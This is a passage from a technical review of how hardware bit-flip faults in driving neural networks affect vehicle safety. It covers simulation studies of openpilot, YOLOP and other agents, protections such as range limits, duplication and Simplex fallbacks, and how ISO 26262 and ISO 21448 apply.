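Huang and Liu directly compared network errors with driving results. They used a network that turns camera images into steering, throttle and brake commands, and tested it on 100 missions in the CARLA simulator, covering 25 routes in each of four types of weather. They flipped random bits in the network's inputs, weights and intermediate values, and gradually raised the probability of each bit flipping.

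The network-level measures were how often a command differed from the fault-free one, and by how much on average. The vehicle-level measures were the share of missions completed without a collision, the share of the route completed and the distance travelled. As the bit error rate rose, the network errors grew gradually, while driving performance fell sharply. Some missions failed even at very low bit error rates, where the network-level measures hardly changed.

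Jha and colleagues found the opposite with random faults, but differences between the experiments could explain this. Huang and Liu apply their error rate to every bit, so many bits can be wrong at once, and their network controls the car without a separate planner or sensor fusion to compensate for its mistakes. They present their results only as curves, so the size of the gap is hard to compare with other studies. They also tried to simulate the accelerator in full detail, but the driving test had not finished after more than a week.

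### Two driving agents with the same kind of fault

In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues flipped two bits in a single weight and left the error in place for the whole drive. They tested openpilot, which relies on a supervising driver, and Learning by Cheating (LBC), a research agent for fully automated driving that outputs five points along the car's intended path. Both drove a curved road in CARLA in cloudy weather.

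They chose 1,000 weights at random for each agent, then repeated the test with the weights that mattered most to the network's accuracy. They estimated a weight's importance as the square of its value multiplied by its gradient, which measures how strongly the error responds to a small change in the weight. A following-distance hazard occurs when the car gets too close to a slower car ahead, and a lane hazard occurs when it leaves its lane by more than a set distance.

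| Agent and faulty weights | Following-distance hazard | Lane hazard | Accident | Driver takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC, no fault | not applicable | 0% | 0% | not applicable |
| LBC, random | not applicable | 5.9% | 5.9% | not applicable |
| LBC, 50 most important | not applicable | 14% | 14% | not applicable |
| openpilot, no fault | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| openpilot, random | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
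| openpilot, 50 most important | 7.9% | 16.3% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

Every hazard with LBC ended in an accident, whereas openpilot rarely crashed. Much of that difference depends on the driver. In about a fifth of the runs with random faults, openpilot returned control to the driver, usually because its planner could not find a workable path. The simulation does not show whether a real driver would have reacted in time. Unlike openpilot, LBC also has no safety checks and had no car ahead of it.

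Openpilot crossed a lane line in 23.4% of the runs with random faults and in 10% of the runs without a fault, so the faults account for about 13 percentage points of the 23.4%.

LBC has separate final layers for turning left, turning right, going straight and following the lane, so a fault in one of them has no effect until the route requires that manoeuvre. Schmedding and colleagues corrupted a weight in the left-turn layer, which made one of the five path points wrong. The car tried to follow a curve through all five points, took the corner too wide and hit a wall.

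### TIARA: from still frames to the vehicle

Testing every possible fault in a moving car takes too long, so Hegde and colleagues developed TIARA, a method that uses still images to choose which faults to test that way. They applied it to YOLOP, the network that Munir also tested, in two driving functions. Lane centring kept the car in the middle of its lane at 12 km/h. Emergency lane keeping ran at 60 km/h and steered only when the car came within half a metre of the lane's edge.

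The tests covered three road scenarios: a straight road, a winding road, and a straight road with another car moving into the lane. Each was run in daylight, at night and in rain, which gives nine combinations.

In the still-image stage, the researchers took three frames from each combination. They flipped the most significant bit of each of the network's 7.94 million weights in turn and measured how far the detected lane centre moved. In the driving stage, they took the 1,000 most damaging faults for each combination and simulated 23 seconds of lane centring with each one. If they use "most significant bit" literally, they flipped only sign bits and left out the more dangerous top exponent bit.

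Driving tests of all 7.94 million faults in all nine combinations would take between 264,000 and 288,000 hours of computing, depending on whether a run takes 13.3 or 14.5 seconds. The two stages together took about 6,650 hours, 40 to 43 times less. However, Hegde and colleagues list 1 second per fault for the still-image stage, while their total implies a third of a second. At 1 second per fault, the two stages would take only about 14 times less.

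An exhaustive driving test is also an unrealistic comparison, because about 16,500 random faults are enough for a margin of one percentage point by the sampling formula given earlier. Testing that many in a moving vehicle would take about 61 hours per combination, compared with 739 hours for TIARA. Random sampling is therefore a faster way to estimate how often faults are dangerous, while TIARA is useful for finding the worst ones.

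To check whether selecting faults with still images had missed any dangerous ones, Hegde and colleagues drove in daylight with 200 high-impact faults, 200 low-impact faults and 200 faults from layers where faults had shown no effect. On the straight road, the largest steering-wheel angle was 8.0 radians with the high-impact faults, 0.41 with the low-impact faults, 0.40 with those from the unaffected layers and 0.39 without a fault. The still images therefore separated the groups well, but up to about 1.5% of low-impact faults could still be dangerous, because only 200 were tested, all of them harmless.

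They also compared TIARA with random sampling, using 1,692 faults for each method. TIARA skipped the layers where faults had shown no effect, which cut the testing time from 56 to 33 hours. On the straight road, 0.24% of TIARA's faults and 0.21% of the randomly sampled faults caused critical steering, a difference of less than one fault. The similar rates support skipping those layers but are weak evidence for the paper's claim that TIARA is better at finding critical faults.

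### What the faults did to the car

The table shows the results for lane centring. Lateral acceleration and steering count as critical if they exceed 1.5 times their fault-free values.

| Conditions | Critical lateral acceleration | Critical steering | Lane changes, all three roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight: straight / winding / other car | 1.2% / 6.5% / 44.4% | 0.5% / 0.5% / 12.6% | 2 |
| Night: straight / winding / other car | 2.0% / 3.1% / 66% | 0.9% / 0.8% / 70.2% | 3 |
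| Rain: straight / winding / other car | 7.6% / 39.7% / 44.8% | 3.8% / 2.3% / 35.1% | 9 |

The percentages with another car are high partly because of the threshold. In daylight, the fault-free lateral acceleration in that scenario was only 0.06 m/s², so a run counted as critical above 0.09 m/s², a level passengers would not notice. The night result is more serious because around 60% of the faults turned the steering wheel by more than 1.5 radians, or about a quarter of a turn, but only three faults at night made the car leave its lane.

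Hegde and colleagues conclude that 0.2% to 0.9% of the tested faults caused critical failures. These percentages match two to nine lane changes in 1,000 runs, but each type of weather had 3,000 runs. If the lane changes in the table are totals for all three roads, the range is 0.07% to 0.3%. Both ranges apply to faults selected as the worst among millions, so a random fault would probably be much less dangerous.

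In one run, a faulty weight had little visible effect for almost seven seconds. The detected lane centre then jumped and the controller turned the wheel sharply. The car was furthest from its normal path 2.4 seconds later, after which the controller corrected most of the error. A test on a few still frames could easily have missed the jump. On the straight road, the largest error in the still frames was only 4 centimetres, yet some of the selected faults rotated the steering wheel by more than a full turn when the car was moving.

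The highest accelerations also raise doubts about the simulation. Hegde and colleagues report lateral accelerations of up to 13.9 m/s² in lane centring. A car driving at 12 km/h in a circle with a radius of 5 metres, about as tight as most cars can turn, reaches only 2.2 m/s². The peaks may come from abrupt movements in the vehicle model or from a higher speed than stated. The number of lane changes is therefore more reliable than the size of the peaks.

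### Lane centring and emergency lane keeping

In daylight, two faults caused a lane change in emergency lane keeping, the same number as in lane centring. This does not show that the two functions are equally vulnerable, because Hegde and colleagues do not report the number of runs for emergency lane keeping. They also tested the functions at different speeds and with mostly different outcome measures.

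The set-ups show why the same wrong output can have different consequences. In the emergency tests, the car drifted towards the edge of its lane at 0.3 metres a second, and the function took over when the car was half a metre from the edge. That left about 1.7 seconds to steer back, so an error lasting two seconds could stop the function from doing so in time.

In lane centring at 12 km/h, the car with the half-degree heading error would take 27 seconds rather than 3.3 to leave its lane, which is longer than the whole test lasted. The low number of lane changes is therefore weak evidence that faults would rarely cause them at motorway speeds, and Hegde and colleagues expect more failures at higher speeds.

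Both functions use only YOLOP's lane lines. Faults in layers 15 to 33 never moved the detected lane centre, partly because some of these layers are used to detect objects and the drivable area instead. An emergency brake that used the same network's object list could be vulnerable to the faults that TIARA skipped. A manufacturer would have to repeat the still-image stage for each function before deciding which layers to protect.

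Hegde and colleagues then ran YOLOP on an NVIDIA Jetson board and the steering controller on a separate real-time computer, connecting both to the driving simulator. They tested five high-impact and five low-impact faults in daylight. Two lane changes occurred with the high-impact faults and none with the low-impact ones, the same as in the pure simulation. Average steering angles were up to 19% larger on the hardware than in the simulation.

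The match suggests that network delays and the real computer's timing did not change the verdict for these ten faults. But the experiment still flipped bits in the weights through software, so it did not test whether physical faults in the board would produce the same errors.

### STAFI: which bit and which moment

Zhao and colleagues separated the question of which bits are faulty from the question of when the fault occurs, which earlier searches had mixed together. Their method, STAFI, flips two bits in openpilot's network during a drive in CARLA. The car starts at 35 mph, 50 metres behind another vehicle, and then meets one of four situations: it follows a bend, the car ahead slows down, the car ahead stops, or another vehicle cuts in.

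The bit search looks among the network's most important weights for bit flips that push the predicted path furthest in a chosen direction. Zhao and colleagues searched for five effects: acceleration, steering left, steering right, and acceleration combined with steering to either side. They did 20 runs for each effect in each situation, 400 in total.

Each fault started either at a random moment or when an error would be especially dangerous. In the second case, an acceleration fault, for example, started when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead and the gap was below a threshold such as 2.5 seconds, which is about 39 metres at 35 mph. Many drivers follow more closely than this, so such moments are common in traffic.

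| Bits | Moment | Following-distance hazard | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | none | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Dangerous | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Selected | Dangerous | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Choosing the bits had a far larger effect than choosing the moment of the fault. At random moments, selecting the bits raised the rate of following-distance hazards from 0.5% to 31%. Also choosing the moment raised that rate by only about a third, and with random bits it made no difference. The small increases in collisions could be due to chance. The clearest effect of choosing the moment was to shorten the average time from fault to hazard, from 6.5 to 3.6 seconds.

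The experiment probably understates how much timing matters. The randomly timed faults all occurred between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive, when the car was moving fast and was already close to the vehicle ahead. On an ordinary journey, a fault at a random moment would often occur on an empty road.

It may also overstate the effect of selecting bits, because the random tests flipped only sign bits, while the search could also choose exponent bits. Schmedding and colleagues' results support this suspicion. When they corrupted the 50 most important weights in openpilot, 7.9% of runs had a following-distance hazard. Zhao and colleagues ranked the weights the same way and corrupted the same number, but flipped only sign bits and found no such hazards.

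The 42.25% figure is an average over the five effects. Faults selected for acceleration caused following-distance hazards in 60% of the runs, compared with 15% for faults selected for steering right. The steering-right faults caused a lane departure in every run, after 1.3 seconds on average. A different mix of effects would change the average, and a car that used the network only for distance control would not be exposed to the steering errors.

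Zhao and colleagues report that STAFI found 29.56 times as many hazards as the strongest alternative. This factor comes from adding the rates of following-distance hazards and lane departures, which gives 118.25% for STAFI and 4% for the alternative. The 4% includes a 1% lane-departure rate that occurs even without a fault. Subtracting this 1% from both totals raises the factor to 39. Neither factor is precise, because the alternative found so few hazards.

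### What can happen and how often it happens

A random test and a worst-case search estimate different quantities. If *p*(*f*) is the probability that a fault, when one occurs, is fault *f*, and *h*(*f*) is the probability that *f* then causes a hazard, a random test estimates

Σ *p*(*f*) × *h*(*f*).

A search looks for the faults with the highest *h*(*f*), however rare they are. The convolutional layers of openpilot's network contain about 5.8 million weights, according to Schmedding and colleagues. Each 32-bit weight has 496 pairs of bits, so there are about 2.9 billion ways to flip two bits in the same weight. If all pairs are equally likely, even a pair that always causes a crash adds only one part in 2.9 billion to the average.

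The 42.25% figure therefore cannot serve as the violation probability in a failure-rate calculation. It does show that two wrong bits can be enough to cause a crash, so the vehicle does not always recover from such faults. It can also help engineers decide which weights to protect, but protecting those weights does not prove that the rest are safe.

If *n* independent random fault tests produce no hazard, the true probability of a hazard is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Jha and colleagues tested 2,400 random faults in DriveAV and none caused a hazard, so the limit is about 0.125%. If a processor had 1,000 FIT of such faults, they would cause at most 1.25 FIT of hazards from silent errors in those scenarios. The rate could be higher on other roads or in heavier traffic.

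The most useful test for an ISO 26262 calculation injects random faults at dangerous moments, because the ASIL already accounts for how rarely those moments occur. Zhao and colleagues ran such a test and found two following-distance hazards in 400 runs. If the runs are treated as independent, the true rate is probably between 0.1% and 1.8%. If uncorrected double-bit errors in the weights occurred at 100 FIT, they would then cause between 0.1 and 1.8 FIT of these hazards. A manufacturer would need to repeat the test with exponent bits included before relying on these numbers.

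The software version and the simulator also limit what the results can support. The main tests used openpilot 0.8.9, from 2021. Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on version 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. With bits selected for acceleration, 35% of the runs had a following-distance hazard and 27.5% ended in a forward collision. The weakness therefore persists in the newer version, although this test covered only two situations.

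Openpilot's network was trained on real roads, so CARLA's simulated images may make it less reliable even without a fault. The fault-free runs show some of this effect, but a fault may also cause a serious error more easily when the network is already uncertain. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often a driver would have taken over, so their collision rates describe the software without a driver to intervene.

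### Faults on a real driving computer

Hardware-in-the-loop tests replace part of the simulation with the computer that would run the software in a car. Yuan and Kurdahi connected CARLA to an NVIDIA Jetson board running separate perception, planning and control programs. The board processed camera images 10 times a second and sent commands 100 times a second. Besides the lost-frame tests described earlier, they used tools to flip bits in the registers of the running programs, injecting one, three or five faults per run.

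Control faults reduced mission success most, followed by planning faults and then perception faults. Control faults were especially harmful in tight bends, and overtaking was more sensitive to planning faults than the other manoeuvres were. Jha and colleagues had similarly found many of their critical faults near the end of the processing chain, where little or no software remains to correct a wrong value.

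This ranking compares harm per fault, not total risk. If the perception network used 95% of the computing time and the controller 1%, random faults would hit perception 95 times as often. A control fault would have to be 95 times as dangerous as a perception fault to contribute equally to the risk. The tests also flipped bits in registers, so they do not show how the car would behave with a wrong weight that stays in memory.

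Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model, FaultGene, to turn a driving scenario and a description of a fault into an executable test. They estimate that this cuts preparation time from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault. But for a campaign with 20 types of fault and 1,000 runs, the total time falls only from 440 to 203 hours, because each run still takes 12 minutes.

The generated tests reproduced the main trends but not always the exact results. They understated the danger in overtaking, the most difficult manoeuvre. When the computer lost 10% of its camera frames during this manoeuvre, the car completed 62% of its missions in the generated tests and 55% in the manually prepared ones.

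Running time also limits how many faults engineers can test on real hardware. At 12 minutes per run, testing a sample of 16,500 random faults would take 137 days on one board. A practical approach is to estimate the hazard rate in simulation and repeat a random subset of the runs on the board, including faults that seemed harmless. Hegde and colleagues checked ten faults from the extremes of their ranking, a sample too small and too selective for this purpose.

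## How detection and fallback change a fault's criticality

A detected fault's criticality depends on the reaction to it as well as on the wrong output. In the driving tests with random weight faults, openpilot returned control to the driver in about a fifth of the runs and almost never crashed. When it returned control, the danger depended on what the driver did next.

### Adding the reaction to the calculation

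The failure-rate formula given earlier counts only dangerous outputs that no safety mechanism catches in time. It leaves out the harm that the reaction itself can do. A fuller estimate is

hazard rate = missed dangerous errors + *q* × (detected errors + false alarms),

where *q* is the probability that the reaction violates a safety goal.

In the invented example, 100 FIT of faults corrupted the output, and 10 FIT of these would have violated the goal. Safety mechanisms caught 90% of those, leaving 1 FIT. Suppose the mechanisms also catch 90% of the harmless errors and brake fully for every error they catch. They then cause 90 FIT of emergency stops. If one stop in 20 ends in a rear-end collision, the stops add 4.5 FIT to the remaining 1 FIT, so detection lowers the total from 10 to 5.5 FIT.

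False alarms can matter far more. One false alarm in 10,000 hours is 100,000 FIT, and with the same *q* it would cause 5,000 FIT of collisions. The ISO 26262 hardware metrics don't count these collisions, because no hardware has failed. To keep them below 10 FIT, false alarms would have to be rarer than one in 5 million hours.

A mild reaction, such as replacing one suspicious number or repeating a calculation, does almost no harm if there is time for it, so *q* is close to zero and frequent false alarms are acceptable.

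### Limiting values to their normal range

Range restriction is a mild reaction to a detected fault. Engineers run the fault-free network on many images and record the highest and lowest intermediate values in each layer. They add checks between the layers that replace any value outside these limits. The checks mainly target flips of the top exponent bit that make a number enormous.

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues use the technique in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their top claim is that the system is "sufficiently safe" despite transient bit flips.

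| Supporting claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|
| The system detects critical errors | Nearly all changed labels coincide with an out-of-range value |
| It corrects them | Far fewer labels change once the limits are active |
| It does not make the remaining errors more severe | The share of critical confusions stays similar or falls |
| Errors it cannot correct do negligible harm | None beyond the assumption that a fallback or a repeated run is available |

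The argument covers only trained image classifiers whose number format has eight exponent bits. It assumes that the simulated bit flips represent real ones, that someone can supply the fault rate, and that the user has defined "sufficiently safe".

Geissler and colleagues flipped one random bit per image in three classifiers, 100,000 times each for weights and for intermediate values. Of the weight faults that silently changed ResNet-50's label, 99.7% also pushed at least one value out of range, which a range check can detect. The lowest share across the six combinations of classifier and fault location was 98.9%.

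There is less evidence on false alarms. No values exceeded the limits on the fault-free test images, but each task had only about 1,000 of these images, so the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or about 100 false alarms an hour at ten passes a second. That rate would be tolerable if each alarm only replaced a few numbers, but not if it stopped the car.

The best correction methods were Clipper, which sets an out-of-range value to zero, and Backflip, which estimates the original value from the size of the wrong one. Both reduced silent label changes at least 38-fold, to about 1% of images or less. Ranger, which moves the value to the nearest limit, was weaker against weight faults. One wrong weight can push a whole area of intermediate values over the limit, and Ranger leaves them all at the maximum.

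On traffic-camera images, the most frequent critical error caused by weight faults was misclassifying a pedestrian as a car, and the two best methods removed over 99% of these cases. Faults in intermediate values most often caused pedestrians or cars to be misclassified as background. The methods removed over 91% of those cases, leaving up to 9% of the missed objects undetected.

The paper combines detection and correction in a risk formula:

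loss probability = fault probability × [(1 − *d*) + (1 − *m*)],

where *d* is the probability of detection and *m* the probability of successful correction. If correction requires detection, the exact factor is 1 − *d* × *m*. The paper's version is larger by (1 − *d*)(1 − *m*), a negligible difference on the safe side when both probabilities are close to 1.

Geissler and colleagues assume that a fallback system or a timely repeat of the run handles infinities and "not a number" results, so that these errors reduce availability but not safety. This assumption is the weakest step in their argument. With ten wrong weights, 22% of VGG-16's runs and 26% of AlexNet's produced such results, and range limits did not help. Repeating the run helps only after the software has reloaded the weights, and until then the car needs another source of perception.

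### Dangerous faults within the normal range

Among ResNet-50 weight faults that kept every value within its limits, only about one in 20,000 changed the label. But a small error doesn't change a classifier's label unless another class overtakes it, whereas a lane network outputs a position, so even a small shift reaches the steering. If Hegde and colleagues flipped only sign bits, as their wording suggests, the faulty weights that caused their lane changes were normal in size, although values computed from them may still have gone out of range.

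*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such errors can be. A sign flip changes a number by twice its size. Flips in the fraction bits, or an exponent bit that falls from 1 to 0, change it by no more than its size. These errors are small compared with 10^38, but an error as large as the value can erase the feature that marks a pedestrian. In the safety case, the lower limit was zero in every layer, so the check could not detect a value that wrongly fell to zero.

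Control faults can also evade the range check. If the copying hardware delivers the previous frame's data, every value is within the normal range, but the output describes an out-of-date road scene. In 8-bit networks, engineers usually fit the number format to the normal range of the intermediate values, so a flipped bit rarely produces a value outside that range for the check to catch. The safety case's context excludes these networks, but many vehicles use them.

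Later work has extended the technique without closing this gap. Syed and colleagues added limits to the linear layers inside transformers' attention blocks, because attention can spread one wrong value across the whole image. Iurada and colleagues' ReLUMax records the highest value each activation function produced in training and later sets anything above it to zero. It reduced critical segmentation errors from 19% to 5% on computer-generated street images, but only from 23% to 13% on real ones. In the worst example, an older method that also zeroes suspicious values removed every person from the image.

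RangeGuard moves the check into the memory. It divides the possible values into ranges, gives each range a short label, and computes check bits for the labels instead of the values. With the 16 check bits that graphics memory already provides for every 32 bytes, it can repair two values even if all 64 of their bits are wrong. Each repaired value is only a typical one for its range, and errors that leave a value in the same range go undetected by design. Ko and colleagues tested RangeGuard on ResNet-50 and language models, but not on a driving network.

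The safety case also depends on its fault model. In Esposito and colleagues' tests, ResNet-18 was less accurate with Ranger than with no protection when the faults were in the arithmetic units. The case therefore gives good support for using range limits against large errors in stored floating-point values, but not for claiming that a whole chip is safe.

### Running the computation twice

Comparing the results of two runs can reveal any difference between them, even when the values are within the normal range. If both runs use the same circuit, the comparison catches a transient fault in one of them, but a stuck bit can corrupt both identically. Using two separate chips catches both kinds of fault. In either case, the two results alone don't show which one is wrong.

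The classic solution is a third computer and a majority vote. Stoffel reduces the cost by starting the third copy only when it is needed:

1. Two computers process the same input and exchange a short code calculated from their results.
2. If the codes differ, a third computer starts the application and processes stored input.
3. The computer whose result differs from the other two stops.
4. The third computer replaces it, and the comparison continues.

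For a lane-detection network that took about 90 milliseconds per image, the comparison added about 6% to the running time in the better of two configurations. Replacing the faulty copy took up to 3.2 seconds. A lorry at 80 km/h covers 71 metres in that time. If it follows a car at the legal minimum of 50 metres and the car brakes fully, the car stops within 22 metres, so the lorry has 72 metres. It needs 71 metres before it reacts and another 36 to stop. (Stoffel gives a total of 143 metres, apparently after adding the wrong braking distance, but the lorry crashes either way.)

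If the lorry instead brakes gently at 3 m/s² as soon as the results differ, it has slowed to 45 km/h by the time the system recovers and can stop 4.6 metres behind the car. It could still fail to follow a bend in the road, so Stoffel proposes that a small safety controller follow the last valid trajectory during the switch and use its own radar to detect a braking vehicle ahead.

Spare circuits on the same chip can take over much faster. *Auto-Healer* (Suvizi and Venkataramani, 2025) runs two copies of a small network on an FPGA, a chip that can be reconfigured after manufacture, and keeps two more copies as spares. The active copies compare results at fixed points, return to a saved state after a transient fault, and switch to a spare after a permanent one. Repair takes 40 nanoseconds for transient faults and 120 nanoseconds for permanent ones, and the repair mechanism uses about 0.8 watts.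 But the whole network runs in 0.95 milliseconds, so it is much smaller than a typical vehicle's perception software. A fault in the shared power supply could also disable all four copies.

### Checking consecutive frames for consistency

Comparing results across successive camera frames is cheaper than comparing them with a second computer's. *ERODE* (Valpreda, Palumbo and colleagues, 2023) adds a tracker after an object detector. Like the trackers described earlier, it waits for new objects to be confirmed and fills gaps when a known object disappears. It estimates the missing object's new position from movement in the image.

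ERODE was tested on street videos with a 16-bit detector, with bits flipped in up to 0.005% of the intermediate values in one of every two to five frames. At the highest rate, the unprotected detector lost about 70% of its precision. ERODE reduced the losses considerably, and its motion estimation needed at most about 15,000 additions per image, compared with roughly 2.5 billion multiplications and additions for the detector.

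The test suits ERODE because fault-free frames always followed the faulty ones. A wrong weight in memory can make ERODE fail, as it can any other tracker. Valpreda and colleagues also note that objects can linger after leaving the scene, and that waiting for confirmation can remove real objects that the detector finds only intermittently.

DiverseAV, which Jha, Cui and colleagues present in *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, handles persistent faults better by comparing driving commands. It runs two copies of the driving software on one processor, sending even frames to one and odd frames to the other. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, but in real recordings a typical pixel differs in 8 of its 24 bits, so a stuck circuit is likely to corrupt the two copies differently. The system raises an alarm if the copies' steering,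 throttle or brake commands differ by more than they did in fault-free training drives.

Each copy processes half the frames, so the total computing load barely rises, but memory use doubles. The table shows how well three detectors found graphics processor faults that led to an accident or a large deviation from the normal path.

| Detector | Alarms that were justified | Dangerous runs detected |
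|---|---|---|
| DiverseAV | 87% | 87% |
| Two full copies on separate processors | 18% | 84% |
| One copy, compared with its own previous output | 17% | 52% |

Full duplication raised more unnecessary alarms because it reacted to small differences that did not endanger the car. It still missed some dangerous runs because the two copies never match exactly, even without a fault, so the comparison needs a tolerance.

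DiverseAV usually raised the alarm well over a second before the accident, but it missed about one in eight of the 37 dangerous runs. Jha and colleagues put the probability of a missed hazard at 0.1%, but they divide by all 3,189 runs, most of which were harmless. The detector raised no alarm in 150 fault-free runs, 50 in each of three scenarios. Each run lasted a minute or less, so this is at most two and a half hours of driving, which is too little to rule out one false alarm an hour.

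### Handing over to a simpler system

The Simplex architecture combines a capable but untrusted controller, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches to the safe one when the vehicle approaches a dangerous state. Because the monitor checks the vehicle's state, the switch does not depend on finding the fault.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex architecture for a small rover. A neural network steers, while a separate program measures distances with lidar. As an obstacle gets closer, this program limits the speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre a second, then stops the rover until a person confirms it may continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the program triggered the stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. The two sides exchanged data in 10 microseconds or less in over 99% of cases.

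Nesti and colleagues compromised on the safety limits by making the side zones smaller, because wider ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. The design is also vulnerable to hardware faults because both controllers run on one chip, separated by software. This separation prevents a crash in one program from spreading to the other, but it doesn't protect them from a failure of the chip's power supply or clock.

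Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, apply the idea to missed obstacles. Their safety layer finds obstacles from the geometry of the lidar points, without a neural network and without classifying them. If it finds one that the network has missed and that the car might hit, it brakes. They prove that the car avoids stationary obstacles above a minimum height if it drives no faster than

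*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*,

where *a* is the braking deceleration, *L* the longest computing delay and *D* the available stopping distance. With 6 m/s², half a second and 60 metres, the limit is 24 m/s, or 86 km/h. If fog reduces the distance to 20 metres, it falls to 46 km/h.

In real recordings, 7,565 obstacles posed a collision risk. The algorithm met the detection requirements for 7,402 of them. Bansal and colleagues checked the other 163 by hand and attributed the failures to oversized reference boxes or to obstacles split into several parts, not to missed obstacles.

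The guarantee does not cover bad lane lines, ghosts, or moving obstacles that approach the car. The safety layer can only slow the car down, so it cannot correct a network that brakes when nothing is there, and its own false detections would add unintended braking. The layer therefore lowers the criticality of a missed obstacle but can raise the risk of violating the goal "no unintended full braking".

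### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A fail-safe system enters a safe state after a fault, often by switching itself off. A fail-operational system keeps working, perhaps in a reduced form, until the vehicle no longer needs it.

An emergency braking assistant can be fail-safe, meaning that after a fault it switches off and warns the driver, who continues without it. Lane centring can also switch off if the driver is attentive, but the handover takes time. Stoffel estimates that a driver takes 1.7 seconds to notice an obstacle and brake. If the driver takes as long to respond by steering, the car with the half-degree heading error described earlier drifts about 0.4 metres at 100 km/h, half the free space in that example.

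A driverless car cannot simply switch off, because nobody would steer. A gentle stop from 100 km/h at 3 m/s² takes about 9 seconds and 130 metres, and something has to keep the car in its lane throughout. A stationary car in a motorway lane is also a hazard, so a better fallback is to drive to the hard shoulder or the next exit. This fallback needs working perception and must not depend on the part that has failed.

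In the DiverseAV tests, Jha and colleagues assume that a backup system brings the car to safety every time the software crashes or hangs. Across all faults in both kinds of processor, the software crashed or hung in 1,672 runs, while 37 runs were dangerous without a crash or hang. If the backup failed in only 2.2% of the 1,672 runs, it would cause as many hazards as those 37. The injected faults do not follow the frequencies of real ones, so the ratio will differ on a real chip. Still, a manufacturer that improves its detector without testing its fallback may be addressing the smaller source of hazards.

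### Protecting everything or only the critical parts

Engineers can protect all parts of a chip equally or concentrate on those that matter most for the driving function. Equal protection stays valid when the manufacturer adds a function, but it takes up chip area and uses energy. It can also trigger many unnecessary reactions, as the low precision of full duplication shows.

Some selective protection needs little extra hardware and works regardless of the function the network performs. In tests by Geissler and colleagues, faults in the top exponent bit caused 99.8% of the silent label changes from weight faults in ResNet-50. That bit is always 0 in weights below 2, so a circuit could force it to 0 whenever it reads a weight, without storing any check bits. This would not work for intermediate values, which can exceed 2. Among faults in those values, the top bit accounted for 96% of the label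 changes in ResNet-50 but only 25% in AlexNet.

Selecting layers by driving function carries more risk. As the YOLOP tests showed, layers that do not matter for lane centring may still matter for emergency braking. A software update could also make other layers critical, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis after each update.

Error-correcting memory, range limits and timers for late outputs add little enough overhead to use everywhere, and most of the reactions they trigger are mild. Duplication adds more overhead but seems justified for control circuits, which range limits protect poorly, and for networks whose failure would violate an ASIL D goal. Hard braking should require stronger evidence than a single exceeded limit, such as a second sensor confirming the obstacle, provided the confirmation arrives in time for braking to prevent the crash.

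## Which standards and approval rules apply

A manufacturer must justify to an assessor, and in many countries to a government, which parts of a chip it chooses to protect. The standard that applies depends on the cause of the failure. ISO 26262 covers hardware faults, such as a flipped bit that makes the perception network miss a pedestrian. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), applies if the network misses the pedestrian while every chip is working correctly.

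### Faults and insufficiencies

ISO 26262 starts from a description of what the function should do and covers departures from it. Werling and colleagues give potholes as an example. If the description does not require the car to slow down on a bad road, driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and the procedure produces no safety requirement about potholes.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though everything works as designed. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard's chain of causes to neural networks in an "otherwise fault-free system". In one example, a car meets a new type of road sign that requires it to stop. The new sign is the triggering condition, and it exposes a functional insufficiency, because the training images contained no similar signs. The network then fails to recognise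 the sign, which is an output insufficiency, and the car may drive on. If the network confuses the sign with another that also requires stopping, no hazard follows.

The two standards call for different remedies. Under ISO 26262, engineers who find a fault are expected to remove it or add a mechanism that handles it. Werling and colleagues argue that this does not work for perception errors. For example, a system might be required to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre. However much engineers improve the network, it will fail this requirement under some combination of light, clothing and background. ISO 21448 therefore allows some errors to remain, provided the manufacturer shows that the risk is acceptable and keeps monitoring it on the road.

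For driver assistance, the two standards are fairly easy to apply separately. The steering limiter described earlier falls under ISO 26262, and field tests can show that the milder errors left to the driver are rare enough, for example one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours. At Level 3 and above, the same network and chip have to satisfy both standards without relying on the driver to handle those errors.

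### Cases on the border

In most cases, the applicable standard depends on whether the car would still have violated the safety goal without the hardware fault, with everything else the same. If so, the problem falls under ISO 21448. Otherwise, it falls under ISO 26262. This test is not enough on its own for three kinds of case.

A small hardware fault can cause a miss when the network is already unsure. Suppose a detector reports pedestrians only when its confidence is at least 0.50, and it gives a pedestrian 0.95 in daylight but 0.52 at dusk. A fault that lowers confidence by 0.05 has no effect on detection in daylight but makes the detector miss the pedestrian at dusk. The car would have braked without the fault, so the miss falls under ISO 26262, although a better network would also have prevented it. If engineers run fault-injection tests only on clear daylight images, they will classify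 this fault as harmless. An ISO 21448 analysis will not find it either, because that analysis assumes working hardware. Fault-injection tests should therefore include difficult images.

ISO 26262 covers slow chips whether the cause is a random hardware failure or a systematic one. A memory defect that develops during a drive is a random failure, and a chip design that never reaches its specified bandwidth, as Elon Musk described for Tesla's HW3, is a systematic one. Pavlitska and colleagues use the standard's procedure to rate late perception output as a hazard, with the safety goal of delivering the output within its deadline. They attribute the delay to the network's heavy demand for computing power, but a defective memory could cause the same delay.

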